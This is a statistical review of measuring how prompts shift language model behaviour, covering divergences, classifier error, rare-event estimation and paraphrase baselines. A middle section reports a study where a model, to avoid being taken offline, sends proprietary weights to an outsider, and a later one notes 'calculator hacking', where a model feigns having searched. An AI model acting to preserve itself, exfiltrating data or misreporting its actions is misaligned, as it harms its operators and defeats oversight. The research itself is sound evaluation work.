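Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much the scoring method can affect a model's measured sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On multiple-choice questions, they first scored four open models by the probabilities of the listed options, then had another model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. With the second method, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell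 from 0.28 to 0.005 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Hua and colleagues name the POSIX paper among the studies that rely on rigid scoring. But POSIX measures changes in probability, not accuracy, and they did not recalculate it, so we can't tell from their result how much of the sensitivity in POSIX would remain after grouping.

Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. For 86% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. For the other 14%, correctness varied with the wording, but gains on some questions must have largely offset losses on others. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, only 52% had consistent results.

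Pairwise scores avoid this cancellation. For comparison, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a score that averages the absolute difference in correctness over all pairs of versions of a question. If a model answers correctly under nine of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs differ, so the score is 0.41.

#### Errors by the classifier

Classifying responses also introduces errors. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of refusals and wrongly labels 2% of other responses as refusals. If a prompt raises the true refusal rate from 1% to 5%, the measured rate rises from 2.9% to 6.4%. The measured difference of 3.5 percentage points is close to the true difference of four, but the measured ratio is 2.2 instead of 5. The false positives nearly triple the baseline rate, so they distort the ratio much more than the difference.

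This calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes with both prompts. If the new prompt makes the model apologize more, a classifier that treats apologies as refusals will count more refusals even when the model helps just as often.

When the classifier is itself a language model, its labels also depend on its prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, measures how often a judge gives the same label under two equivalent wordings of its instructions, and how often it does so when the same wording is repeated. The gap between the two rates separates the effect of the wording from ordinary inconsistency. The benchmark also reports agreement corrected for chance, because a judge that answers "yes" to nearly everything will nearly always agree with itself.

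Hua and colleagues got almost the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge when they replaced their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini. A classifier also does not have to be a language model. For the mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

#### The choice of categories

Even with a perfect classifier, someone has to decide which differences matter. *Propaganda AI* (2025) avoids choosing categories in advance by grouping two responses together only if GPT-4o-mini judges that each implies the other. "I can't help with that" and "I can't help with that because it is illegal" belong to different groups, since the second implies the first but the first doesn't imply the second. A prompt that made the model explain its refusals would therefore cause a large shift between these groups, but no shift if responses were classified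 only as "refuses" or "helps".

Categories can also be too broad. If a model stops refusing outright and starts giving vague, useless answers, a two-way split between "refuses" and "does not refuse" may record a large rise in compliance. A third category for responses that neither refuse nor comply would show what happened.

### Scripted responses, behaviours and answer tokens

Sampling and classifying responses takes time, and a rare behaviour may never appear in the sample. Researchers can avoid both problems by reading a probability directly from the model. This may be the logprob of one scripted response, such as "I can't help with that", or the probability of a single answer token, such as a "B" that stands for refusing, but neither is the probability that the model refuses.

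A scripted response is only one wording of a behaviour, so its probability is a lower limit on the behaviour's probability. A prompt that asks for formal English might make "I can't help with that" a hundred times less likely, even if the model refuses just as often but writes "cannot" instead. Scripted responses are still useful when the exact text matters, as with a password that a model must not reveal.

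The probability of an answer token depends on the question that offers it as an option. Researchers often look at only two tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.003 and "B" has 0.001, rescaling gives "A" 75%, although the model would begin its response with neither token 99.6% of the time. A model that chooses "refuse" from a list may also act differently without the list.

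### From answer tokens to actions

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested how well answer tokens predict actions in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They gave the model a goal it could preserve only by doing something harmful. One goal was to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes, and one harmful act was to send proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. They combined 14 goals with 18 harmful acts to create 252 conflicts.

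In the simplest version, the model read a few lines and answered "A" or "B". Jaipersaud and Creager subtracted the logit of the refusal label from the logit of the harmful one. This logit margin equals the log-odds of the harmful option when only the two labels count, so a margin of 0 means a 50% chance of each option and a margin of 3 means a 95% chance of the harmful one. The researchers averaged the margins over five wordings of the question and both orders of the options, because models can favour a label or a position.

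#### Where the answer token predicted the action

In the first test of actions, the model answered the same short question and then had to call one of two tools. One tool carried out the harmful act, and the other declined it. To see how the answer affected the action, the researchers inserted each answer token in turn, even when the model would rarely have chosen it. In the instructions for the tool call, they told the model that it could reconsider.

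It seldom did. After the harmful answer, it made the harmful tool call in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After the refusal, it did so in 71 of 2,520. With an adjustment for the wording and order of the prompts, the probabilities were 98.1% and 3.4%, which gives a simple prediction:

probability of a harmful call ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × probability of choosing the harmful answer

Letting these two probabilities vary between conflicts barely improved the predictions for held-out conflicts. In this setting, the probability of an answer token is therefore a good estimate of how often the model will act harmfully. But the task nearly repeated the question, since the model saw its own answer and then chose between the same two options.

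#### Added context and freer responses

For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote a fictional scenario that contained all the necessary facts. When the model still had to answer with a single label, the scenario lowered its margins:

new margin ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × old margin

The order of the conflicts stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But similar shifts in log-odds can have very different effects on probability. By this formula, the chance of the harmful option falls from 99% to 12% in a conflict with an old margin of 5, but stays above 99% in one with an old margin of 12.

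The researchers then kept the same scenario but let the model either describe its next action in a sentence or choose one of five tools. A judge model classified each response as harmful, a refusal or neither. The average probability of the harmful option was 37.5% with the forced choice. The sampled rate of harmful actions was 47.8% in free text and 73.8% with tools.

For individual conflicts, the gap could be much wider. In the conflict about being taken offline, the harmful answer had an average probability of 0.84 in the short question. With the scenario added, its probability was below 0.001 in all ten versions of the forced choice. Yet in the same scenario, all ten free-text responses and all ten tool calls were harmful. This may be partly because the forced choice describes the act as a transfer to "an unauthorized outside party", whereas in free text the model wrote about sending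 a checkpoint bundle to an evidence mailbox.

#### Refusing and never reaching a decision

The final experiments placed the model in a simulated office mailbox, where it could make up to 16 tool calls. In one version, the prompt showed the relevant messages and named the harmful act as the only way to preserve the goal. In another, it showed the messages but left the model to work out which act would preserve the goal. In the last, the model also had to find and open the messages.

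A model may have a low rate of harmful actions because it refuses or because it does neither of the two things the researchers are looking for. Jaipersaud and Creager separate these possibilities with an identity:

rate of harmful actions = share of responses that reach a resolution × harmful share of those

A resolution is either the harmful act or a refusal. The table gives results for the same 94 conflicts, with refusal rates calculated from the published shares.

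| Setting | Harmful | Refused | Neither | Harmful share of resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, free text | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 52.1% |
| Scenario, one tool call | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 84.9% |
| Mailbox, act named | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 59.0% |
| Mailbox, act not named | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% | 17.6% |

Harmful actions increased from free text to a tool call entirely because the harmful share rose. If that share had stayed at 52.1%, the slightly lower rate of resolutions would have reduced harmful actions to 45%.

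With unopened messages, the rate of harmful actions was 2.8%, but the model also refused less often than in the other mailbox versions. Only 15 of the 1,880 runs hit a limit on calls or length, so nearly all unresolved runs ended with some other action. A developer who saw only the 2.8% could wrongly conclude that the model reliably refuses. A model better at finding the relevant messages might reach the conflict more often and cause more harm.

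Log-ratios are useful for this kind of breakdown because they turn a product into a sum. When the model had to open the messages itself, the rate of harmful actions fell to about a ninth, a log-ratio of −2.2. The fall in resolutions accounts for −1.3, and the fall in the share of resolutions that were harmful accounts for −0.9.

#### Limits of the study

The results come from one model, and its training may have made it respond differently to labelled options and tool calls in ways that other models do not. The identities apply to any model, but the numbers, and even the direction of the effects, may differ. The prompts also described the organisation and its records as fictional, which could affect how readily the model acts.

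The categories added some uncertainty. One of the researchers labelled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 25. Agreement was lowest, at six out of ten runs, in the version that showed the messages without naming the harmful act. In three of the five disagreements, the model had sent a polite request and the judge had counted it as a threat. Only three of the 30 runs were labelled as refusals, which is too few to check that category.

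The choice of conflicts also matters. When Jaipersaud and Creager allowed for the possibility of other goals and harmful acts, the drop in resolutions between the mailbox versions held up, but the 95% intervals for the drop in the harmful share then included zero. In the version with unopened messages, 25 of the 94 conflicts produced no resolution, so they contribute nothing to the 17.6% in the table.

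## Can the measures be estimated reliably?

The probability difference for a single behaviour is the easiest measure to estimate. A log-ratio or a KL divergence can depend almost entirely on a probability too small to measure. Estimates of total variation distance (TV) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) tend to be too high in small samples. Token logprobs remove much of the sampling error, but they may be incomplete or describe a different distribution from the one users see.

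### When a behaviour never appears

Suppose a behaviour appears in none of 1,000 baseline outputs and in five of 1,000 prompted outputs. A plug-in estimate treats these observed shares as the true probabilities, so the log-ratio is ln(0.005/0), which is infinite.

Researchers usually avoid the infinity in one of two ways. Some add 0.5 or 1 to the count of each outcome, "behaviour" and "no behaviour", under each prompt. Others set a minimum probability, such as one in a million. The table shows how much the choice matters.

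| Treatment of the zero | Ratio | Log-ratio | KL(Q‖P), nats | JSD, nats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plug-in) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.0017 | 0.005 |
| Add half a count | 11 | 2.4 | 0.0082 | 0.0012 | 0.005 |
| Add one count | 6 | 1.8 | 0.0058 | 0.0010 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of one in a million | 5,000 | 8.5 | 0.038 | 0.0017 | 0.005 |

The ratio ranges from 6 to 5,000, but the difference barely changes. Adding counts also makes the ratio depend on the sample size. With 0 of 10,000 baseline outputs and 50 of 10,000 prompted outputs, the observed rates are still 0% and 0.5%, but adding half a count now gives a ratio of 101 instead of 11.

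In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a count, because it alters the data less than adding a whole count. Either choice keeps the ratio finite, but neither gives information about the true baseline.

A zero count still sets an upper limit on the true probability p. The chance that n independent outputs all lack the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 outputs. Even if the prompted rate were exactly 0.5%, its ratio to the unprompted rate could be as low as 1.7.

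There is no corresponding lower limit, so the ratio could also be in the billions. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of ordinary size will almost always contain no occurrences, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Distances that appear by chance

When a prompt change has no effect, the true TV is zero, but the plug-in TV can be well above zero. If the model has 50 possible answers, all equally likely, and a researcher samples 100 answers with each prompt, each answer should appear about twice per sample. By chance, some will appear four times in one sample and once in the other. These gaps all count as positive amounts in TV, so they cannot cancel, and the plug-in TV averages about 0.38.

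The plug-in JSD in this example averages about 0.15 nats, seven times the JSD of Case B, where the rate of a behaviour really did rise from 50% to 70%. The plug-in KL(Q‖P) is nearly always infinite, because the prompted sample almost always contains an answer that the baseline sample lacks.

For k equally likely outcomes and n samples per prompt, the plug-in TV between identical distributions averages roughly

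√((k − 1)/(πn))

In the example, increasing the samples per prompt from 100 to 10,000 lowers the average to 0.04, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many samples.

The bias can change how prompts rank. It is larger when a prompt makes the answers more varied, because the sample is spread over more outcomes, and when the sample is smaller. A study that samples 100 answers for one prompt and 1,000 for another could estimate a larger TV for the first prompt even if its true effect is smaller.

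#### Permutation tests

A distance above zero is not by itself evidence of a difference, as *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) notes. A permutation test shows how large the distance would be by chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies one to prompts as follows:

1. Sample the same number of outputs with the original prompt and the changed one, and compute the distance between the two samples.
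2. Pool the outputs, shuffle them, and split them into two new groups of the same size.
3. Compute the distance between the new groups, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.

If the prompt change has no effect, the outputs all come from the same distribution, so the labels are interchangeable. In the example with 50 answers, most TVs computed after shuffling the labels would be between 0.30 and 0.47. A measured TV of 0.42 would therefore be consistent with no effect, while 0.60 would be strong evidence of one.

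The test can detect only changes that affect the chosen distance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* uses a similarity score to compare the meanings of outputs, so the test would miss any change that doesn't affect those scores. Even when the p-value is tiny, the measured distance is still biased upward and overstates the size of the effect.

The same test shows that the five occurrences in the earlier example are only weak evidence of an effect. If the prompt had no effect, each occurrence would be equally likely to land in either group. All five would land in the prompted group about 3% of the time, and all five would land in the same group, prompted or not, about 6% of the time.

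#### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. It draws new samples from the observed outputs with replacement, recalculates the measure for each one, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose a behaviour appears in 20 of 1,000 baseline outputs and 50 of 1,000 prompted outputs. The difference is three percentage points, with an interval of about 1.4 to 4.6. The ratio is 2.5, with an interval of about 1.5 to 4.2. Both estimates are informative because the behaviour appeared often enough under both prompts.

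If the outputs come from many queries, the program should resample whole queries. Even a thousand responses to ten queries give little information about other queries, so resampling individual responses would make the interval too narrow.

A bootstrap fails when a behaviour never appears. If none of 1,000 outputs show the behaviour, no resample of them will either, so the baseline would seem to be exactly zero with no uncertainty. The bootstrap also works badly for TV when the true distance is small, because resampling adds random gaps to those already in the data. In the example with 50 answers, the bootstrapped TVs would average more than 0.5, even further from the true value of zero.

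#### Coarser categories

Using fewer categories reduces the bias. If the researcher merges the 50 equally likely answers into two groups of 25, the average TV due to chance falls from 0.38 to about 0.06. But merging can also hide a real change, so the result depends on the grouping. The researcher should choose the groups before looking at the results, because trying many groupings and keeping the one with the largest shift will produce a shift even in random data.

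### What returned logprobs leave out

A researcher who can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary at a given position can calculate all the measures there without sampling. Running an open model locally makes this possible. A commercial interface may return log probabilities for only the most probable tokens, and the number varies, so researchers should report how many they received.

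#### Missing tokens

Tokens outside the returned list have a known total probability, because all the probabilities add up to 1. A researcher can keep the tokens that appear in both prompts' lists and pool everything else into one category. Merging tokens never increases TV, KL or JSD, so the result is a lower bound on the full value.

The probability of the pooled category also limits how far the pooled value can fall below the true one. If the category has a probability of 0.01 under both prompts, the pooled value is too low by at most 0.01 for TV and 0.007 nats for JSD.

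KL has no such limit. Suppose the probability of one missing token rises from 10⁻¹² to 0.005, while the total probability of the others falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The pooled category still has probability 0.01, so the pooled divergence is unaffected. But the full KL(Q‖P) is 0.108 nats, more than in Case B.

If an interface can score any token on request, random sampling can estimate how much the unlisted tokens contribute to the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calculates exact terms for the listed tokens, draws one token at random from outside the list, and adds that token's term divided by the chance of drawing it. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over many draws approaches the full divergence.

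#### Temperature and top-p

The returned logprobs may also describe the model's probabilities before the program applies sampling settings such as temperature. A temperature of 0.5, for example, doubles the log-odds, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 in the original probabilities becomes a rise from 0.69 to 0.84 in the outputs users see.

Top-p sampling can change the result more abruptly. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model has only two possible answers, "help" at 0.91 and "refuse" at 0.09. "Help" reaches the threshold alone, so users never see a refusal. If a new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11, both answers are kept and users see refusals 11% of the time, even though the probabilities computed from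 the returned logprobs differ by only two percentage points.

Settings that drop tokens can also make KL infinite. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programs that run the same model but keep the top 20 and top 30 tokens respectively. Only the second program can produce the extra ten tokens, so KL in one direction is infinite, however rare those tokens are, while TV changes only by their probability. Two prompts with the same top-p setting can have this problem too, because the program keeps different tokens for each prompt.

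A list of top tokens is complete if it covers every token the program is allowed to pick. For instance, Qwen has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, but its developers recommend sampling from only the top 20. Those 20 probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, would then be enough to calculate the distribution from which each token is sampled.

#### Answers that vary between calls

A model may return slightly different logprobs each time it processes the same text. Price and colleagues measured this in five Qwen models, using different programs for one part of the calculation. Some programs gave identical results when they processed a request alone, but not when they processed it in a batch with other people's requests, as commercial services do.

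Averaging repeated calls can separate such noise from a real difference. In one comparison, two settings produced noisy but apparently different probabilities. As the researchers averaged more calls, the estimated TV between the settings fell until it was no larger than the TV between two runs of the same setting. Both settings were using the same program. For another pair, the estimate settled at a positive value, showing that the programs differed. A prompt study can make the same check by sending the baseline prompt twice and measuring the distance between the results.

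### Estimating divergences over whole responses

There are too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate whole-response divergences from samples. The simplest way to estimate KL(Q‖P) is to sample responses with the new prompt, calculate the log-ratio of each from its token logprobs under both prompts, and average the log-ratios. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that many repetitions would average to the true KL, but a single estimate can be far off.

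An estimate of KL from a small sample can be far from the true value. In case C, the probability of a behaviour rises from one in a trillion to 0.02, and the true KL is 0.455 nats. A sample of ten outputs usually lacks the behaviour, and the estimate is then −0.02 nats, although KL can never be negative. If the behaviour appears once, the estimate is 2.35 nats.

Training software often uses a version of the estimate that cannot be negative. It adds p/q − 1 to each log-ratio, where p and q are the response's probabilities under P and Q. This extra term averages zero over responses drawn from Q. But p/q becomes very large when the sample includes a response that was much more likely under P, so the term can add more noise than it removes.

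#### Exact averages at each position

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise by summing the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position, as described in the previous section. The estimate then varies only with which prefixes the model samples, whereas the simple estimate also varies with which token it samples after each prefix.

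If the behaviour in Case C were a single token at the start of a response, the method would give exactly 0.455 nats for that position every time. In general, its variance is never higher than the simple estimate's, and its result cannot be negative because each position's KL is at least zero.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One wrote film reviews, and the other had further training to make its reviews positive. The team used 512 openings of two to eight tokens and sampled 4,000 continuations of each one. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation, combined over the openings.

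| Estimator | One response per opening | Ten responses per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Non-negative version | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact KL at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the exact method needs about half as many responses for the same precision. The non-negative version did much worse than the simple average. Its largest errors came from negative reviews, which the first model often wrote but the second seldom did. It also averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical problems with very large ratios.

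The exact method takes little extra computing, because the model already calculates probabilities for the whole vocabulary when it writes each token. But the researcher needs all of those probabilities under both prompts, not just the ones for the top tokens.

#### Whole-response TV

TV over whole responses is not a sum over positions, but a researcher who can calculate the probability of any response can still estimate it easily. TV equals the average, over responses from the baseline, of

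max(0, 1 − q/p)

Each response contributes a number between 0 and 1, so no single response can dominate the result as it can with KL. The standard error for n responses is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 responses.

Estimation is much harder when the researcher has only sampled responses and not their probabilities. Price and colleagues prove that their best method for this case needs more queries by a factor of roughly the response length times the number of possible tokens at each position. That factor is about 4,000 for a 200-token response with 20 possible tokens at each position. The method also needs an interface that can continue any text the researcher gives it, because it samples many next tokens after the same beginning.

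### Reaching probabilities that sampling cannot

To measure a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p, a researcher needs about 100/p sampled responses. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion, that is about 100 billion responses.

Importance sampling reduces this number by taking samples from a different distribution, one in which the behaviour is common, and correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the tiny probabilities in the rewording experiment. Each response that shows the behaviour counts as

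original probability of the response / altered probability of the response

and every other response counts as zero. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the original probability.

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, and an altered model shows it half the time by making every response that shows it 500,000 times as likely. Each occurrence then counts as 0.000002. If 50 of 100 samples from the altered model show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.000001, with a standard error of about 10%. Sampling from the original model would need 100 million responses for the same precision.

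The method can go badly wrong if the altered model misses some versions of the behaviour. For example, the behaviour might have two wordings, each accounting for half of its probability under the original model. Suppose the altered model produces the first wording half the time but leaves the second as rare as before. Nearly every batch of 100 samples will then give an estimate of about half the true value, and the estimate will look reliable because the batches agree closely. In about one batch in 20,000, the second wording will appear, count as 1 and push the estimate to 0.01, which is 10,000 times too high.

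#### Iterative Unalignment

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model automatically. In most of its experiments, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in a response. Training makes the token more likely at every position but penalises the altered model for moving away from the original, as measured by the exact KL at each position. The penalty becomes stronger when a few samples start to have much more weight than the rest.

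They tested 319 events in GPT-2 and the larger Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. To check the results, they calculated accurate reference values for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For each of a set of ordinary responses, they added up the chosen token's probability at every position before it first appears, then averaged the sums. Every response contributes to the average, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the standard errors of the reference values were about 1%. A prompt study could use the same calculation whenever a single token identifies the behaviour.

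For GPT-2 responses of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the altered model took another 38,400 samples per event. Including this training, plain sampling still required at least 800 times as much computation as the method.

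The advantage disappears for more common events. In one test, the event was a ten-token response containing "the", "was" and "and" in that order, which has a probability of about 0.26%. The method needed 96 samples, compared with 1,156 for plain sampling, but it took about 59 times as much computation once training was included.

These results come from small models and events that a computer can recognise exactly. A behaviour such as giving dangerous advice has many more possible wordings, so the altered model could miss more of them. The estimates are also only modestly accurate for comparing prompts. If the estimates for two prompts are each wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, their ratio is wrong by a factor of 100.

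### How to score an estimate of a rare probability

Like researchers who compare prompts, those who compare estimation methods must choose a measure, in their case of how far an estimate is from the truth. The table gives three common measures for a behaviour with a true probability of one in a million.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared log error, in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
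| Ten times too high | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | infinite |

Under squared error, the penalty for an estimate ten times too high is 100 times the penalty for one ten times too low, and an estimate of zero is penalised only slightly more than the low one. Squared log error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor. Itakura–Saito loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate, and it penalises an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor.

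Wu and Hilton chose Itakura–Saito loss because it depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so the most common events do not dominate the average. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. If a forecaster thinks 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ are equally plausible, the mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is also the right prediction of how often the event will occur. Squared log error would reward an answer of 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times lower.

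#### A reversal between two estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that which method looks better can depend on the choice of loss. They used Wu and Hilton's test, in which methods estimate how often random text makes a chosen token the model's most probable next token. The true probabilities, calculated from about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of text, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers.

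One of Wu and Hilton's methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's internal states into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. The method produces many artificial states from few real ones but tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

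The new method did better on all three models under squared log error, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better under Itakura–Saito loss because it rarely made severe underestimates. Both rankings are valid, since users differ in which errors matter most to them. Someone looking for a catastrophic risk may prefer a method that errs on the high side, while someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms may not.

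Another problem was that importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input text for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss under both measures. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by fitting an adjustment to each method's estimates before scoring them, and concluded that importance sampling generally did best. But fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

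#### Errors too rare to see in a test

Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out that the average relative squared error can depend on extreme overestimates that a test is unlikely to include. Relative squared error is the square of (estimate/true value − 1), so an underestimate can score at most 1, but an estimate 100 times too high scores 9,801.

In the example with two wordings, nearly every batch has a relative squared error of about 0.25. One batch in 20,000 has an error of about 100 million, which raises the true average to about 5,000. A test with 1,000 batches would usually include no such batch, so its average error would be about 0.25.

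They instead report, in powers of ten, the error that 95% of estimates stay within. A few runs are enough to measure this reliably, but it excludes the worst 5% of estimates by design. In the example, it would show that most estimates are about half the true value, but not the rare jump to 0.01.

### Scoring predicted rates after a release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI scored predictions of how often a new model would misbehave in real use. To make the predictions, they removed the last response from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared the predicted rates with those in real conversations.

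The error of each prediction is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller, after adding half a count to avoid zeros. A prediction that is twice or half the actual rate therefore has an error of 2. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst was off by a factor of 21, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

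For their statistical tests they used a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If K of N responses show a misbehaviour with a predicted rate of p, the score per response is

−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p))/N

A lower score is better. A prediction's score exceeds the best possible score by the KL divergence of the observed rate from the predicted rate, with "misbehaves" and "does not" as the two outcomes. The score therefore gives more weight to common misbehaviours than the symmetric ratio does.

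For extremist content, the predicted rate was 1.3 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6, so the prediction was off by a factor of 3.5. For harassment, the predicted rate was 36.5 and the actual rate was 63.4, a factor of only 1.7. Negative log-likelihood still penalized the harassment prediction about three times as much, because harassment was much more common.

The team preregistered the hypothesis that their predictions would beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The predictions had a better negative log-likelihood in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average, so the test did not support the hypothesis. By symmetric ratio, the predictions beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

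Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. The largest error was only about 2.5 between two sets of simulated responses from the same system, one based on older conversations and the other on newer ones.

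## Has the choice of measure changed the findings of prompt experiments?

The choice of measure has changed some findings, mostly about small effects. In one experiment, a gender effect was statistically significant by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and KL divergence but not by the number of changed answers. In another, using JSD instead of total variation distance (TV) reversed which of two nationalities had the larger effect on a model's answers. In several experiments, however, the choice of measure mattered less than whether the researchers compared their edit with an ordinary rewording of the prompt.

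### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning. If a researcher replaces "he" with "she" and the model gives a different diagnosis, the patient's gender may be the cause, or the model may be sensitive to any small change in the text. Yang and colleagues, who swapped the patient's gender in medical questions, separate these explanations with a paraphrase baseline, which is the output change caused by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Their method has four steps:

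1. Measure what fraction of the prompt's tokens the edit changes.
2. Have a language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same fraction of tokens.
3. Measure how far the output moves from the original prompt to the edited one, and from the original to the paraphrase.
4. Subtract the paraphrase's effect from the edit's effect for each question, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

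In one 58-token description of a patient, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase has to alter as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger rewordings change more answers. A one-word edit would look harmless next to a paraphrase that rewrote half the text. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%.

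#### Diagnosis questions

The first test used 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. The models were two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Model and measure | Gender swap | Paraphrase | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, changed answers | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| 8B, JSD | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
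| 70B, changed answers | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |
| 70B, JSD | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

The comparison with paraphrases gives no clear evidence that the patient's gender affects the smaller model's diagnoses more than wording does. Without that comparison, a researcher could have reported that the model changes 15% of its diagnoses because of gender.

The larger model changed half as many answers as the smaller one after a gender swap, but the swap had a detectable effect beyond rewording only in the larger model. Changed answers and JSD agree on both points, so the rewording baseline, rather than the choice of measure, altered the conclusion here. The larger model's effect beyond rewording is still small, and no test compared the two models directly.

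#### Triage questions

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of MedPerturb, a 2025 study that found gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. MedPerturb used mutual information, which measures how much a model's answers before an edit reveal about its answers afterwards.

The new experiment used descriptions of 100 patients and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. The researchers tested two Llama models with five measures: changed answers, JSD, KL, mutual information and the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between the answers before and after the edit. They tested each combination against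 the paraphrase baseline, for a total of 120 tests.

Only five of the 120 tests were significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five concerned colourful language in the smaller model, and four of them used JSD or KL. The fifth was on the question about managing at home, where colourful language changed answers 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. On the question about visiting a clinic, the differences in JSD and KL were significant, but a six-point difference in changed answers was not. Mutual information was not significant in any test, so a researcher who combined the original study's measure with the new baseline would have found no significant effect.

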